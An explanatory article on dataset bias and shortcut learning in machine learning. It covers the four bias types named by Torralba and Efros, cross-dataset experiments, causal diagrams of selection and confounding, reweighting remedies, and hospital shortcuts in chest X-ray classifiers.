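# Taxonomies of dataset bias and shortcut types in machine learning

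## What a shortcut is and why its source matters

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in a model's dataset but not elsewhere. A model trained to diagnose pneumonia may rely on signs of which hospital took the X-ray, and a model trained to find cows may rely on grass. Shortcuts usually result from dataset bias, a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it is meant to represent. In 2011, the computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros named four types of bias, and later authors have extended or replaced their list. The types differ in how the misleading property got into the data, which matters because a fix that works for one source can be useless or harmful for another.

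A dataset is a collection of examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer that a model learns to predict. A cue is any property of the input that a model could use to predict the label, intended or not. A spurious correlation is an association in the data between the label and a cue that the task's designers do not want the model to use. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation even if no model learns the corresponding shortcut, because a shortcut is a property of the model rather than the data.

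### Birds and their backgrounds

The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset for testing whether a model recognises a bird or the scenery behind it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. *ExMap* (2024) lists 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

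A rule that ignored the bird and used only the background would correctly classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and misclassify the other 240.

Whether the background counts as spurious depends on what the designers want. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that someone who wanted to sort the same pictures by habitat would need the background, and the bird's features would be the unwanted cue. Neither the pixels nor the strength of the association can determine which cue is spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give a definition that requires the unwanted attribute to occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that this leaves out perfect correlations, and they seem right. If every waterbird picture carried a photographer's signature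 and no landbird picture did, the signature would still be the wrong cue to use.

The most cited definition of a shortcut is based on how a rule performs in testing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. Of the rules that fit the training data, only some also work on new examples drawn in the same way, and fewer still work on examples that differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts work on the first kind of new example but fail on the second. In the paper's toy demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to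 guessing when location no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what shape they had.

The common practice of testing on a random held-out part of a dataset therefore cannot expose a shortcut, because that part contains the same spurious correlation. The definition also doesn't specify where the cue came from. Different communities have given the same failure different names, including "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was actually watching the questioner's face. Efforts to bring this work together were still under way in April 2026, as in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026).

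### Ordinary training and how to measure its failures

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average error over the training examples. Rare combinations therefore contribute very little to that average. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

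Three measures come up again and again in this literature:

- AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Average precision goes down the model's ranking, takes the share of true positives so far at each point where another positive turns up, and averages those shares.
- Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst.

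With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds (weighting each group by its share of the training set) but 60.0% on the worst group, a gap the average hides. The network used both bird and background, since a rule based only on background would score zero on that group. Such a mixture is probably more common than a pure shortcut outside toy examples.

### A trace and an association

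A model can learn a shortcut only if the cue can be recovered from the input and correlates with the label in the training data. A remedy can target either condition.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, put both into one line of probability. Let $x$ be a medical image, $y$ the diagnosis on record and $a$ the group a patient belongs to, such as an age band. Then

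$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\, P(a \mid x).$$

The factor $P(a \mid x)$ is the trace, or how much the image reveals about the group. The association is in $P(y \mid x, a)$, which differs between groups if, for example, doctors have under-diagnosed one of them. If the image reveals nothing about the group, a model has to apply the same weighted average of the groups' $P(y \mid x, a)$ to everybody. Knowing the group also doesn't help when $P(y \mid x, a)$ is the same for every group.

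They then kept the association fixed while the trace varied. In eleven pairings of a medical dataset with a patient attribute, they relabelled a random quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They used separate classifiers to measure how well the group could be predicted, and the AUC ranged from 0.642 (sex, from one set of retinal photographs) to 0.986 (sex, from one set of chest X-rays). The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when this AUC was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the loss increased with the AUC and was mostly in the mislabelled group.

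The formula predicts this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. All six pairings above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below it are skin or retinal images, so readability varies with the kind of image. False labels can also do harm when the trace is missing. By the same formula, their effect then spreads thinly over all the groups, so comparing groups will not detect it.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) varied the association instead. JPEG compression leaves faint patterns in an image's pixels that people do not notice. The researchers recompressed every training picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with one of 22 settings, and tied each class of object to one setting with a probability they could vary. Every picture therefore carried a compression trace, however strong the association. When the setting was unrelated to the class,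 a simple classifier working from the trained network's internal features could identify the setting only slightly better than chance. As the association grew stronger, the features contained more information about compression. When it was strong, the network's accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs recompressed by the same rule.

The same study tested both kinds of remedy. The first weakened the association between camera settings and subject matter by selecting training pictures, from captioned web images, in which the two were less correlated. The camera then tended to interfere less with recognition. The second removed part of the trace by blurring pictures during training. This noticeably reduced sensitivity to compression and similar processing and slightly reduced accuracy, but it did little about traces of the camera itself.

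A remedy can remove the trace from the image or break its correlation with the label, and it is easy to misjudge which it does. Cutting the birds out of Waterbirds and showing them on plain grey would remove the trace. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that learns to separate bird from scenery using 287 hand-labelled masks, so that a program can swap the backgrounds. If the program picks the new backgrounds at random, the scenery stays visible but no longer correlates with the label.

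### Causal diagrams

Researchers in this area use causal diagrams to show why a cue goes with a label. An arrow from A to B means that setting A to a different value, with everything else held constant, would change the probabilities of B's values. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a radiologist who uses a scan to decide whether to refer a patient for further tests. Altering the scan could change the decision, but not the reverse, so the arrow runs from scan to decision. Leaving out an arrow from A to B is also an assumption, often a strong one, that A has no direct effect on B.

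Two variables can go together with no arrow between them if they have a common cause, or confounder. Suppose a photographer takes 100 bird pictures on a coast and 100 in a forest. The coast has more waterbirds and also more water to stand in front of. With invented numbers:

| Place and background | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Share of waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, water | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Coast, land | 16 | 4 | 80% |
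| Forest, water | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Forest, land | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Both places, water | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| Both places, land | 32 | 68 | 32% |

Two variables are marginally independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Bird and background are not marginally independent in the last two rows, where a water background raises the chance of a waterbird from 32% to 68%. But they are conditionally independent given the place. Once you know the picture comes from the coast, the chance of a waterbird is 80% whatever the background.

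A common effect does the reverse. Take 400 photographs, 100 for each combination of bird and background, so that the two are marginally independent. An editor who prefers typical pictures keeps 95 of every 100 in which bird and background match and 5 of every 100 in which they don't. Among the 200 photographs kept, 95% of the waterbirds are on water, as in Waterbirds, but only the editor's selection links bird and background.

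Diagrams show this with a selection node, S, which equals 1 for examples in the dataset. Anything computed from a dataset is conditional on S = 1, because the dataset doesn't include the rejected examples. Castro and colleagues describe a skin-cancer dataset with labels confirmed by biopsy. Doctors order a biopsy only for a lesion that already looks suspicious, so the dataset misrepresents pigmented lesions in general. Greenland, in *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020), argues that a realistic diagram of a human field study should always include a selection node, and admits that most introductions, including some of his own, fail to stress this. He adds that selection can distort results even when S is not a common effect.

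### A test for classification schemes

The 95% pattern in Waterbirds could therefore have arisen in several ways. An editor could have produced it by rejecting some photographs. Steinmann and colleagues depict it as the result of a common cause, the bird's own characteristics, which determine both where it lives and what people call it. In fact, the dataset's makers chose each background based on the bird's label. The counts could be identical in all these cases, but the fixes would differ. If an editor caused the pattern, going back to the rejected photographs is enough. In the coast-and-forest case, taking more pictures in the same way reproduces the association, however many are taken, so somebody has to balance birds and backgrounds on purpose.

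This suggests that a distinction between types of bias is useful if the two types call for different remedies. Whether a photographer's signature sits in the left or right corner of an image is a real difference between datasets, but it isn't a useful distinction because the remedy is the same for both.

The idea owes much to Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), who argue in *No Fair Lunch* that biases can look alike in the data and still need different treatment. In two of their medical examples, an attribute is correlated with a disease. In brain scans, age is correlated with Alzheimer's disease because it is a risk factor, as it will still be in the clinic. In pictures of skin lesions, race may be correlated with the biopsy result merely because some patients have less access to a dermatologist and never enter the dataset. Adversarial training, which penalises a model if its internal features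 reveal the attribute, is reasonable to try on the second problem, but on the first it would discard information that doctors use. In a third example, a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in one language than in another, so the labels are wrong and the images may need to be labelled again. These cases are constructed, so they show that a bias's origin can matter, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

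The Alzheimer's example reflects a theorem that Jones and Glocker (2025) prove in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. When a model will meet data distributed exactly like its training data, if stripping out group information removes anything ordinary training would have used, it also reduces the model's predictive information. Using this remedy therefore assumes that the association will change. Jones and Glocker also compared stripping with ordinary training on test data free of the bias. When the group was easy to read from the images, stripping improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group and left it about the same for the other. When the group was hard to read, stripping made accuracy substantially worse for both. By the test above, it is therefore worth distinguishing cases by how readable the trace is and by whether the association is expected to persist.

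## The four types of bias named in 2011

Researchers had criticised image datasets before the four types of bias were named in 2011. In *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (2006), Ponce, Berg and colleagues examined the datasets then used to train and compare object recognisers, especially Caltech101, which covers 101 kinds of object. Torralba, a co-author, averaged all the pictures of each kind pixel by pixel. Many of the objects were still easy to recognise in the averages, because most pictures showed one centred object in a stock pose with little around it. If the objects had varied in position and pose, each average would have been a nearly uniform blur.

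The group worried that a method could learn the regularity as a shortcut, and that a better method might score no higher because the pictures were too easy. Accuracy on Caltech101 rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006, but the three best methods used quite different models of an object, and the group was unsure whether the rise meant progress in recognising objects at all.

The PASCAL challenge, a recognition contest first held in 2005, had two test sets. The first came from the same sources as the training pictures, and the second from new ones such as Google image search. Entries did worse on the second. Ponce and colleagues summarise an experiment that helps explain why. A classifier that used only the background outside the object's marked region could often name the object in the first test set. It did worse on the second, where it was close to guessing for bicycles. Using background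 and object together worked no better than using the object alone. Shuffling the backgrounds among the training pictures, much like the background swapping proposed for Waterbirds, reduced performance on the original test pictures little or not at all.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros turned this kind of comparison into a systematic test. They argued that researchers had built each new dataset in reaction to the biases of earlier ones, but had ended up with much the same biases because they didn't clearly understand where those biases came from. Torralba and Efros first trained a classifier to guess which of twelve datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

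The main experiment used six datasets that all had "car" and "person" among their labels. SUN09 and LabelMe consist mostly of whole scenes, and Caltech101 and MSRC mostly of single objects. The other two were PASCAL VOC 2007 and ImageNet. In the classification task, a model had to find all the pictures that contained the object. The researchers described each picture by counts of recurring local patterns and trained a support vector machine, a standard method that fits a boundary between two sets of examples. They trained each classifier on 500 pictures with the object and 2,000 without, all from one dataset, so that the larger datasets had no advantage. They tested it by having it rank 50 pictures with the object and 1,000 without from each of the six datasets, and averaged the results of 20 such runs. Guessing would give an average precision of about 5%.

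The results for cars are below. The last two columns rearrange the same scores by test set.

| Dataset | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on the others | Drop | Trained on the others, tested on it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% | 10.6 | 62% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% | 28.5 | 16% |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% | 22.7 | 36% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% | 29.4 | 49% |
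| Caltech101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% | 39.4 | 59% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% | 34.1 | 50% |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% | 27.5 | 48% |

On average, a car classifier lost about half its average precision when tested on datasets other than the one it was trained on. The Caltech101 classifier was nearly perfect on Caltech101 but poor on every other dataset, and Torralba and Efros thought that Caltech101 "should have been retired long ago". Detection, where the model must also locate the object in the image, showed the same pattern, with the mean for cars falling from 72.4% to 44.8%.

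For single datasets, Torralba and Efros reported the first of the two drops, which compares a classifier's scores on different tests. Their percentages therefore mix bias in the training set with the difficulty of the test set. PASCAL looks almost unbiased at 7%, but its classifier scored 35.2% on PASCAL and did better on three easier tests, with 43.9% on ImageNet, 44.2% on Caltech101 and 39.4% on MSRC. For "person", the difference in difficulty was large enough to make the drop negative, at -31% for PASCAL and -63% for ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier found people with an average precision of 20.7% on ImageNet and 76.7% on Caltech101.

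Comparing different classifiers on one test set avoids this problem. On ImageNet's "person" test, the classifiers trained on the other five datasets averaged 13.1%, against 20.7% for ImageNet's own. On PASCAL's test, they averaged 13.2%, against 20.7% for PASCAL's own. Both negative drops therefore become losses of more than a third. The headline fall for cars, from 53.4% to 27.5%, still holds because every test set has the same weight in both averages. Caltech101 accounts for part of that fall, but even without the classifier trained on it, the average falls from 44.6% to 27.6%.

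### What a foreign example is worth

If data from elsewhere are less useful, one can ask how much less. Torralba and Efros answered with an exchange rate. Let $AP_i^j(n)$ be the average precision on dataset $j$ of a car detector trained on $n$ examples from dataset $i$. The value $\alpha$ of one example from $i$, when the test is on $j$, is the number that satisfies

$$AP_j^j(n) = AP_i^j(n/\alpha).$$

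On the PASCAL test, one LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars, so it takes nearly four LabelMe cars to replace one PASCAL car. On the LabelMe test, one PASCAL car was worth 0.50 LabelMe cars. Every rate between two different datasets was below 1, though no theory requires this. On the Caltech101 test, examples from the other datasets were worth nothing.

Accuracy also grows slowly with the amount of data, so a low rate means that many more examples are needed to improve it. PASCAL had 1,250 cars to train on, and the researchers estimated that a modest gain of perhaps ten points of average precision would take ten times as many, or 12,500. If each LabelMe car counts as 0.26 of a PASCAL car, that is about 48,000 LabelMe cars, which they rounded to 50,000. They judged such datasets "better than nothing, but not by much" for a system in the real world.

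*When More is Less* (2023) reports that, across four chest X-ray datasets and nine diagnoses, adding a second hospital's images to the first's lowered worst-group accuracy across the two hospitals in 43% of settings. The paper attributes the harm to a spurious correlation that merging the datasets creates. If one hospital has more cases of a disease, any trace of the hospital in the image becomes a cue for the diagnosis, even if neither dataset contained that shortcut on its own. Balancing the merged data helped in some cases but not reliably. An exchange rate cannot express this kind of harm, because it assumes that every example helps and that only the amount varies.

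### The four culprits and their remedies

Torralba and Efros proposed four types of bias as likely causes of the drop, rather than as established findings, and suggested remedies for three of them.

Selection bias, in their sense, means that a dataset is skewed towards particular kinds of images, such as street scenes, nature scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. They noticed that datasets gathered automatically seemed to fare better than those gathered by hand, but search engine results are skewed too. They advised drawing on several sources, such as search engines in different countries, or better, starting from a large collection of unlabelled images and paying many people online to label it.

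Capture bias arises because photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways. The object is nearly always in the middle, and a Google image search for "mug" returned mugs that almost all had the handle on the right. To reduce this bias, Torralba and Efros suggested flipping the images left to right (which reverses any writing), shifting or distorting them slightly, or cropping them. They conceded that capture bias might be similar across datasets, in which case their own experiment would not detect it. For example, a classifier that recognised mugs only by a right-hand handle would pass the test on every dataset where the handles point right.

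They used "label bias", or "category bias", to mean that categories are often vague and that different labellers may give the same thing different names, such as "grass" and "lawn" or "painting" and "picture". They offered no remedy for it, and their remedies for the other biases would not help, since adding or flipping pictures does not settle whether to label something "grass" or "lawn".

Negative-set bias occurs when the pictures without the object don't represent the rest of the world. A classifier trained on them can be overconfident and bad at telling the object from other things. For instance, nearly all photographs of boats include water, so a classifier may rely on the water rather than the boat unless the negatives include many pictures of water without boats. Torralba and Efros recommended borrowing negatives from other datasets. Another option was to run standard algorithms over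 a huge unlabelled collection, keep the pictures they identify as containing the object, and have people remove those that do, but the resulting dataset is biased against the algorithms used to build it.

The researchers isolated only negative set bias, by testing detectors against negatives pooled from all six datasets. For the other three types, the evidence is that performance drops and that each explanation is plausible. *SNAP* (2025) has since tested capture bias directly, using photographs of objects taken under controlled lighting at many camera settings. Label bias was probably small in the 2011 experiment because people mostly agree on what "car" and "person" mean, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much label bias matters for other categories.

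Torralba and Efros also don't clearly separate selection bias from capture bias. Early in the paper, they list a preference for urban or rural scenes among the "capture biases", but a few pages later they use street and nature scenes as examples of selection bias. Defending the algorithms, they remark that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. The racing car looks like selection bias, the rear view looks like capture bias, and the word "defines" suggests a problem with the label.

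Selection bias and capture bias call for partly different remedies. Selection bias requires other pictures, whereas capture bias can sometimes be treated by altering the existing ones. But flipping a rear view of a car never produces a side view, so someone would have to photograph the car again. It may be more useful to ask whether transforming the images can supply the missing variety than whether the photographer or the collector caused the gap.

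### Separating the shared from the peculiar

A year later, Torralba and Efros joined three colleagues in an attempt to correct for bias without diagnosing it. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), treated each dataset as a distorted sample of one visual world. A linear classifier gives each feature of an image a weight and adds up the results. Theirs learned one set of weights $w$ for the visual world and a correction $\Delta_i$ for each dataset $i$, by minimising

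$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i\rVert^2 + C_1\sum_i L_i(w) + C_2\sum_i L_i(w+\Delta_i).$$

Here $L_i(v)$ is the total penalty for examples in dataset $i$ that the weights $v$ put on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The shared weights $w$ must therefore do reasonably well on every dataset, while $w+\Delta_i$ has to work only on dataset $i$. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ balance these two requirements. A very large $\lambda$ forces the corrections $\Delta_i$ towards zero, which amounts to pooling all the data, while $\lambda=0$ puts no penalty on differences between the datasets' own weights. To classify pictures from a new dataset, one uses $w$ alone.

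They tested this on PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. For cars, classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset had a mean average precision of 0.743. A single classifier trained on all four datasets reached only 0.699 and did worse on every test than the classifier trained on that dataset alone, even though its training data included everything that classifier had seen. The shared weights reached 0.709, and adding each dataset's correction raised this to 0.742.

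The main test used a dataset that the model had never seen. Across five kinds of object, the shared weights beat plain pooling by 2.8% in classification and 0.7% in detection. These gains are small compared with a drop of about half. Classification uses the whole picture and detection only the part inside a box, so the larger gain in classification might mean that more of the correctable bias lies in the surroundings than in the object. However, the two tasks also used different features and amounts of data, which could explain the difference.

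The corrections captured real differences between the datasets. Khosla and colleagues used them to guess which dataset a picture came from, a task the corrections were not trained for, and in seven of eight cases a dataset's own correction was the best at picking out its pictures. For cars, SUN09's correction gave weight to the sky, since many of its cars are on open highways, while Caltech101's favoured the centre of the image and cars seen from the side. Highways would count as selection bias and side views as capture bias, but the method puts both in the same vector without distinguishing them. It can remove only what differs between datasets. If all four show cars on roads, the road stays in $w$ as part of the visual world.

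### Testing the types again with neural features

All this work used hand-designed features. By 2015, researchers commonly described images using the late-layer activations of a neural network already trained on ImageNet, and some hoped that these features would eliminate dataset bias. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) tested this on twelve datasets in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*.

They list capture, label and negative bias, and largely fold selection bias into capture bias. They see capture bias mainly as a difference in which images occur, whereas label and negative bias change how labels relate to images. If so, better features could remove capture bias by describing a car in the same way however it was photographed, but they could not fix the other two.

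Two of their datasets make a good test because ETH80 consists of laboratory pictures, with toys for cars, while MSRCORID shows real objects. The table gives the average precision of a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on the other. In the last column, the test negatives come from the training dataset, so only the positives come from the other one. The researchers ran that version only for cows.

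| Object | Trained on | Tested on | Hand-designed features | Neural features | Neural features, familiar negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | MSRCORID | ETH80 | 9.7 | 95.8 | |
| Car | ETH80 | MSRCORID | about 25 | 93.5 | |
| Cow | MSRCORID | ETH80 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 51.5 |
| Cow | ETH80 | MSRCORID | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

Neural features almost closed the gap between toy and real cars but barely helped with cows, although the same features scored above 90% on both datasets when the training and test images came from the same one. Tommasi and colleagues conclude that capture bias depends on the class, and suggest that cows are harder because they are living things, which change shape and vary more.

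The last column complicates that explanation. With neural features, the two cow classifiers failed about equally badly, but familiar negatives greatly improved one and did not help the other. A good part of the first classifier's failure therefore came from the negative set rather than from how the cows were photographed. This is a real example of the situation described earlier, where the same failure has different causes. The evidence is thin, though, because each test had only 18 cow pictures. Familiar negatives also make the task easier, since the classifier has already learned to reject pictures like them.

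Tommasi and colleagues infer that negative bias persists whatever the representation. Their results support this, although changing the features changed which dataset was affected. Under hand-designed features, the ETH80 classifier gained from familiar negatives, rising from 2.3% to 23.5% on PASCAL's cows, while the MSRCORID classifier gained almost nothing.

They also found a likely case of label bias. A classifier trained on Caltech256, a successor to Caltech101, repeatedly detected people in ImageNet pictures labelled "umbrella" or "laptop". The pictures often did contain people, but ImageNet gave each picture only one label, so the test counted these correct detections as errors.

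The percentage drop came in for criticism too. A 75% drop from a perfect score, they point out, isn't the same as a 75% drop from a score of 25%. Their replacement is

$$CD = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{Self}-\text{Mean others})/100}},$$

where "Self" is the score at home and "Mean others" the average score elsewhere, both in per cent. Values above 0.5 indicate bias, which they describe as more serious the closer $CD$ gets to 1. As the two scores can differ by at most 100, however, $CD$ can never exceed 0.73. It also still compares scores on different tests, so an easy foreign dataset can hide bias just as before.

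Khosla's method usually beat plain pooling with hand-designed features, as it had in 2012, but usually did worse than plain pooling with neural features. Tommasi and colleagues suspect that richer features capture more of what is peculiar to each dataset, which leaves less in common for the method to find. In a related experiment, it helped to have a classifier label some pictures from the new dataset and then also train on the ones it was most confident about. This requires pictures from the setting where the model will be used, but not labels for them.

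The gap has not closed since. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reported that a current detector learned both diseases adequately within a single collection of grape leaves, but failed almost completely when trained on either of two collections and tested on the other. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the 2011 experiment with six modern collections of between 12 million and 2 billion images. These have no labels in common, so they trained networks to recognise altered copies of the same picture and compared the error on held-out images. For each collection, the network trained on that collection did best. With the total number of images held constant, a mixture drawn equally from all six had the lowest average error. Mixing may have done no harm because, unlike in the hospital study, there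 were no diagnoses for the source to correlate with.

Their results also offer some support for selection as a cause. On images from DataComp, the network trained on DataComp had an error of 1.772, and the network trained on LAION had an error of 1.787. Both datasets draw on the web archive Common Crawl. The network trained on photographs from Flickr had an error of 2.668.

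## Selection and confounding: how a cue comes to go with the label

Selection can link a cue to a label, as it did when the editor rejected most of the mismatched bird pictures. This can happen even if selection removes examples of only one combination of cue and label. Suppose a factory has 4,000 photographs of parts. Half show faulty parts, and half the photographs in each group have a timestamp in the corner. An inspector then deletes 90% of the photographs of faulty parts without a timestamp, because nobody can match them to a production batch.

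| Photographs | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, timestamp | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Before, no timestamp | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After, timestamp | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After, no timestamp | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

The timestamped pictures are the same as before, but a timestamp now raises the chance of a fault from 9% to 50%.

Not every skewed collection rule does this. Write $r_{cl}$ for the share of examples that a collector keeps, with $c=1$ if the cue is present and $l=1$ if the label is. The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the cue divided by the odds without it, so it equals 1 when the two are independent. Selection changes it to

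$$OR_{\text{kept}} = OR_{\text{before}} \times \frac{r_{11}\,r_{00}}{r_{10}\,r_{01}}.$$

In the factory, $r_{01}$ is 0.1 and the other rates are 1, so the odds ratio rises from 1 to 10. If the inspector had deleted 90% of all faulty parts, or 90% of all pictures without a timestamp, the odds ratio would have stayed at 1. Selection creates an association only if the rate for some combination of cue and label differs from the product of a rate for the cue and a rate for the label.

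Joseph Berkson showed in 1946 that selection can make two diseases correlated among hospital patients even when they are unrelated in the population. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) explains that the correlation arises because both diseases affect who is admitted and the analysis includes only people in hospital.

### An association that nobody selected

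A common cause can produce an equally strong association without anyone discarding data. Suppose two hospitals send 1,000 scans each, and 400 patients at the first have the disease, compared with 100 at the second. Every scan carries its hospital's mark, and a classifier that uses only that mark ranks all scans from the first hospital above all scans from the second.

The AUC compares each of the 500 diseased patients with each of the 1,500 healthy ones, which makes 750,000 pairs. The classifier ranks the diseased patient higher in 400 × 900 = 360,000 pairs and lower in 100 × 600 = 60,000. In the other 330,000 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the pairs are ties and count half. The AUC is (360,000 + 165,000) / 750,000 = 0.70, although the classifier detects no sign of the disease. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5.

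Ranking the factory's remaining photographs by timestamp also gives an AUC of 0.70, so the score can't tell the two cases apart.

"Hospital" is shorthand here for the real common cause, which is whatever brings sicker people to the first hospital, such as an older local population. Moving a patient to that hospital would change the mark on the scan but wouldn't make the patient ill. Comparing scans within one hospital still removes the association between the mark and the illness, because the common cause affects the mark only through the hospital.

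### Why the remedies differ

The factory can correct for its selection by weighting each picture by one divided by its chance of inclusion. The 100 remaining pictures of faulty parts without a timestamp each had a 10% chance, so each gets a weight of 10. Together they count as 1,000, and the four groups are equal again. Epidemiologists call this inverse probability weighting. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, a study includes four untreated women of similar age and immune-cell count, and three drop out. The fourth gets a weight of 4 to represent herself and the other three.

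Weighting works only if the included cases resemble the excluded ones they stand in for. If an inspector kept the 100 parts with the most obvious faults, weighting them to represent 1,000 parts would produce the equivalent of 1,000 obvious faults. The inclusion rates must therefore account for everything that independently predicts both inclusion and the outcome, and Hernán and colleagues point out that we can never be sure we have recorded all of it.

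Weighting also fails if an inclusion rate is zero, because the sample has no examples of that kind to weight. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026) trained robot-control models on two tasks, each recorded from its own camera viewpoint. When the researchers swapped the viewpoints, some models followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction and carried out the wrong task. No weights could have balanced the training set, because it had no recordings of either task from the other viewpoint.

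Even when every combination is present in the data, reweighting has to use the right groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, built chest X-ray data in which selection links pacemakers to fluid around the lungs. The two match (both present or both absent) in 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. Sex and diagnosis are already balanced, so weighting by those two changes nothing. Weighting by pacemaker and diagnosis lowers the overall match to 50%, but by the paper's proportions it would still be 73% in one sex and 36% in the other. Only weighting by all three variables restores the unbiased distribution. In the paper's experiments with various remedies, some groupings gave worse results than ordinary training.

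In the two-hospital case, every scan had an inclusion rate of 1, so every inclusion weight is also 1 and the association remains. As with the coast and forest pictures, more scans wouldn't help, but the model's developers could compare patients within each hospital or balance the disease rates. If they keep 200 of the first hospital's 400 diseased patients and 300 of the second's 900 healthy ones, along with everyone else, both hospitals have a disease rate of 25% and the mark no longer helps predict disease. This discards 800 scans. Weights could achieve the same balance while keeping every scan, but they would have to be based on each hospital's disease rate rather than on inclusion rates.

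Balancing the hospitals creates an artificial population, unlike correcting for selection, which recovers a real one. The real disease rates are still 40% and 10%, so balancing would remove information useful to a model meant only for those two hospitals, as Jones and Glocker's theorem implies. The model's predicted probabilities would also need adjusting to each hospital's disease rate.

A classifier can rank patients well at a new hospital even when its original cutoff no longer works there. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested classifiers trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. One classifier still ranked patients well for fluid in the lungs, with an AUC above 0.82. But with a cutoff tuned on the NIH data, it detected less than 1% of the Stanford cases, down from 42%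 at the NIH.

Comparing cases within levels of a common cause can also test a model. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, matched and reweighted patients so that their probability of disease before the X-ray was no longer associated with the diagnosis. The models then performed worse, so their original scores had depended partly on the mix of patients.

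### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The best-known measurement of a hospital shortcut is by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH (pneumonia rate 1.2%), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) and 3,807 from a network in Indiana (1.0%). They trained the same kind of neural network on the NIH data, the Mount Sinai data or both, and tested it on patients it had not seen. They used the Indiana data only for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

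| Trained on | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on its two parts. Within each hospital, it did no better than the network trained there alone, except for a gain of 0.003 at Mount Sinai. Most of its apparent advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays.

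The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, which people often attribute to the shortcut, is a difference between scores on different test sets. The percentage drops of Torralba and Efros have the same problem. On the Indiana test, the network trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three. That ranking is uncertain because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the table doesn't show that combining the hospitals' data hurt performance there.

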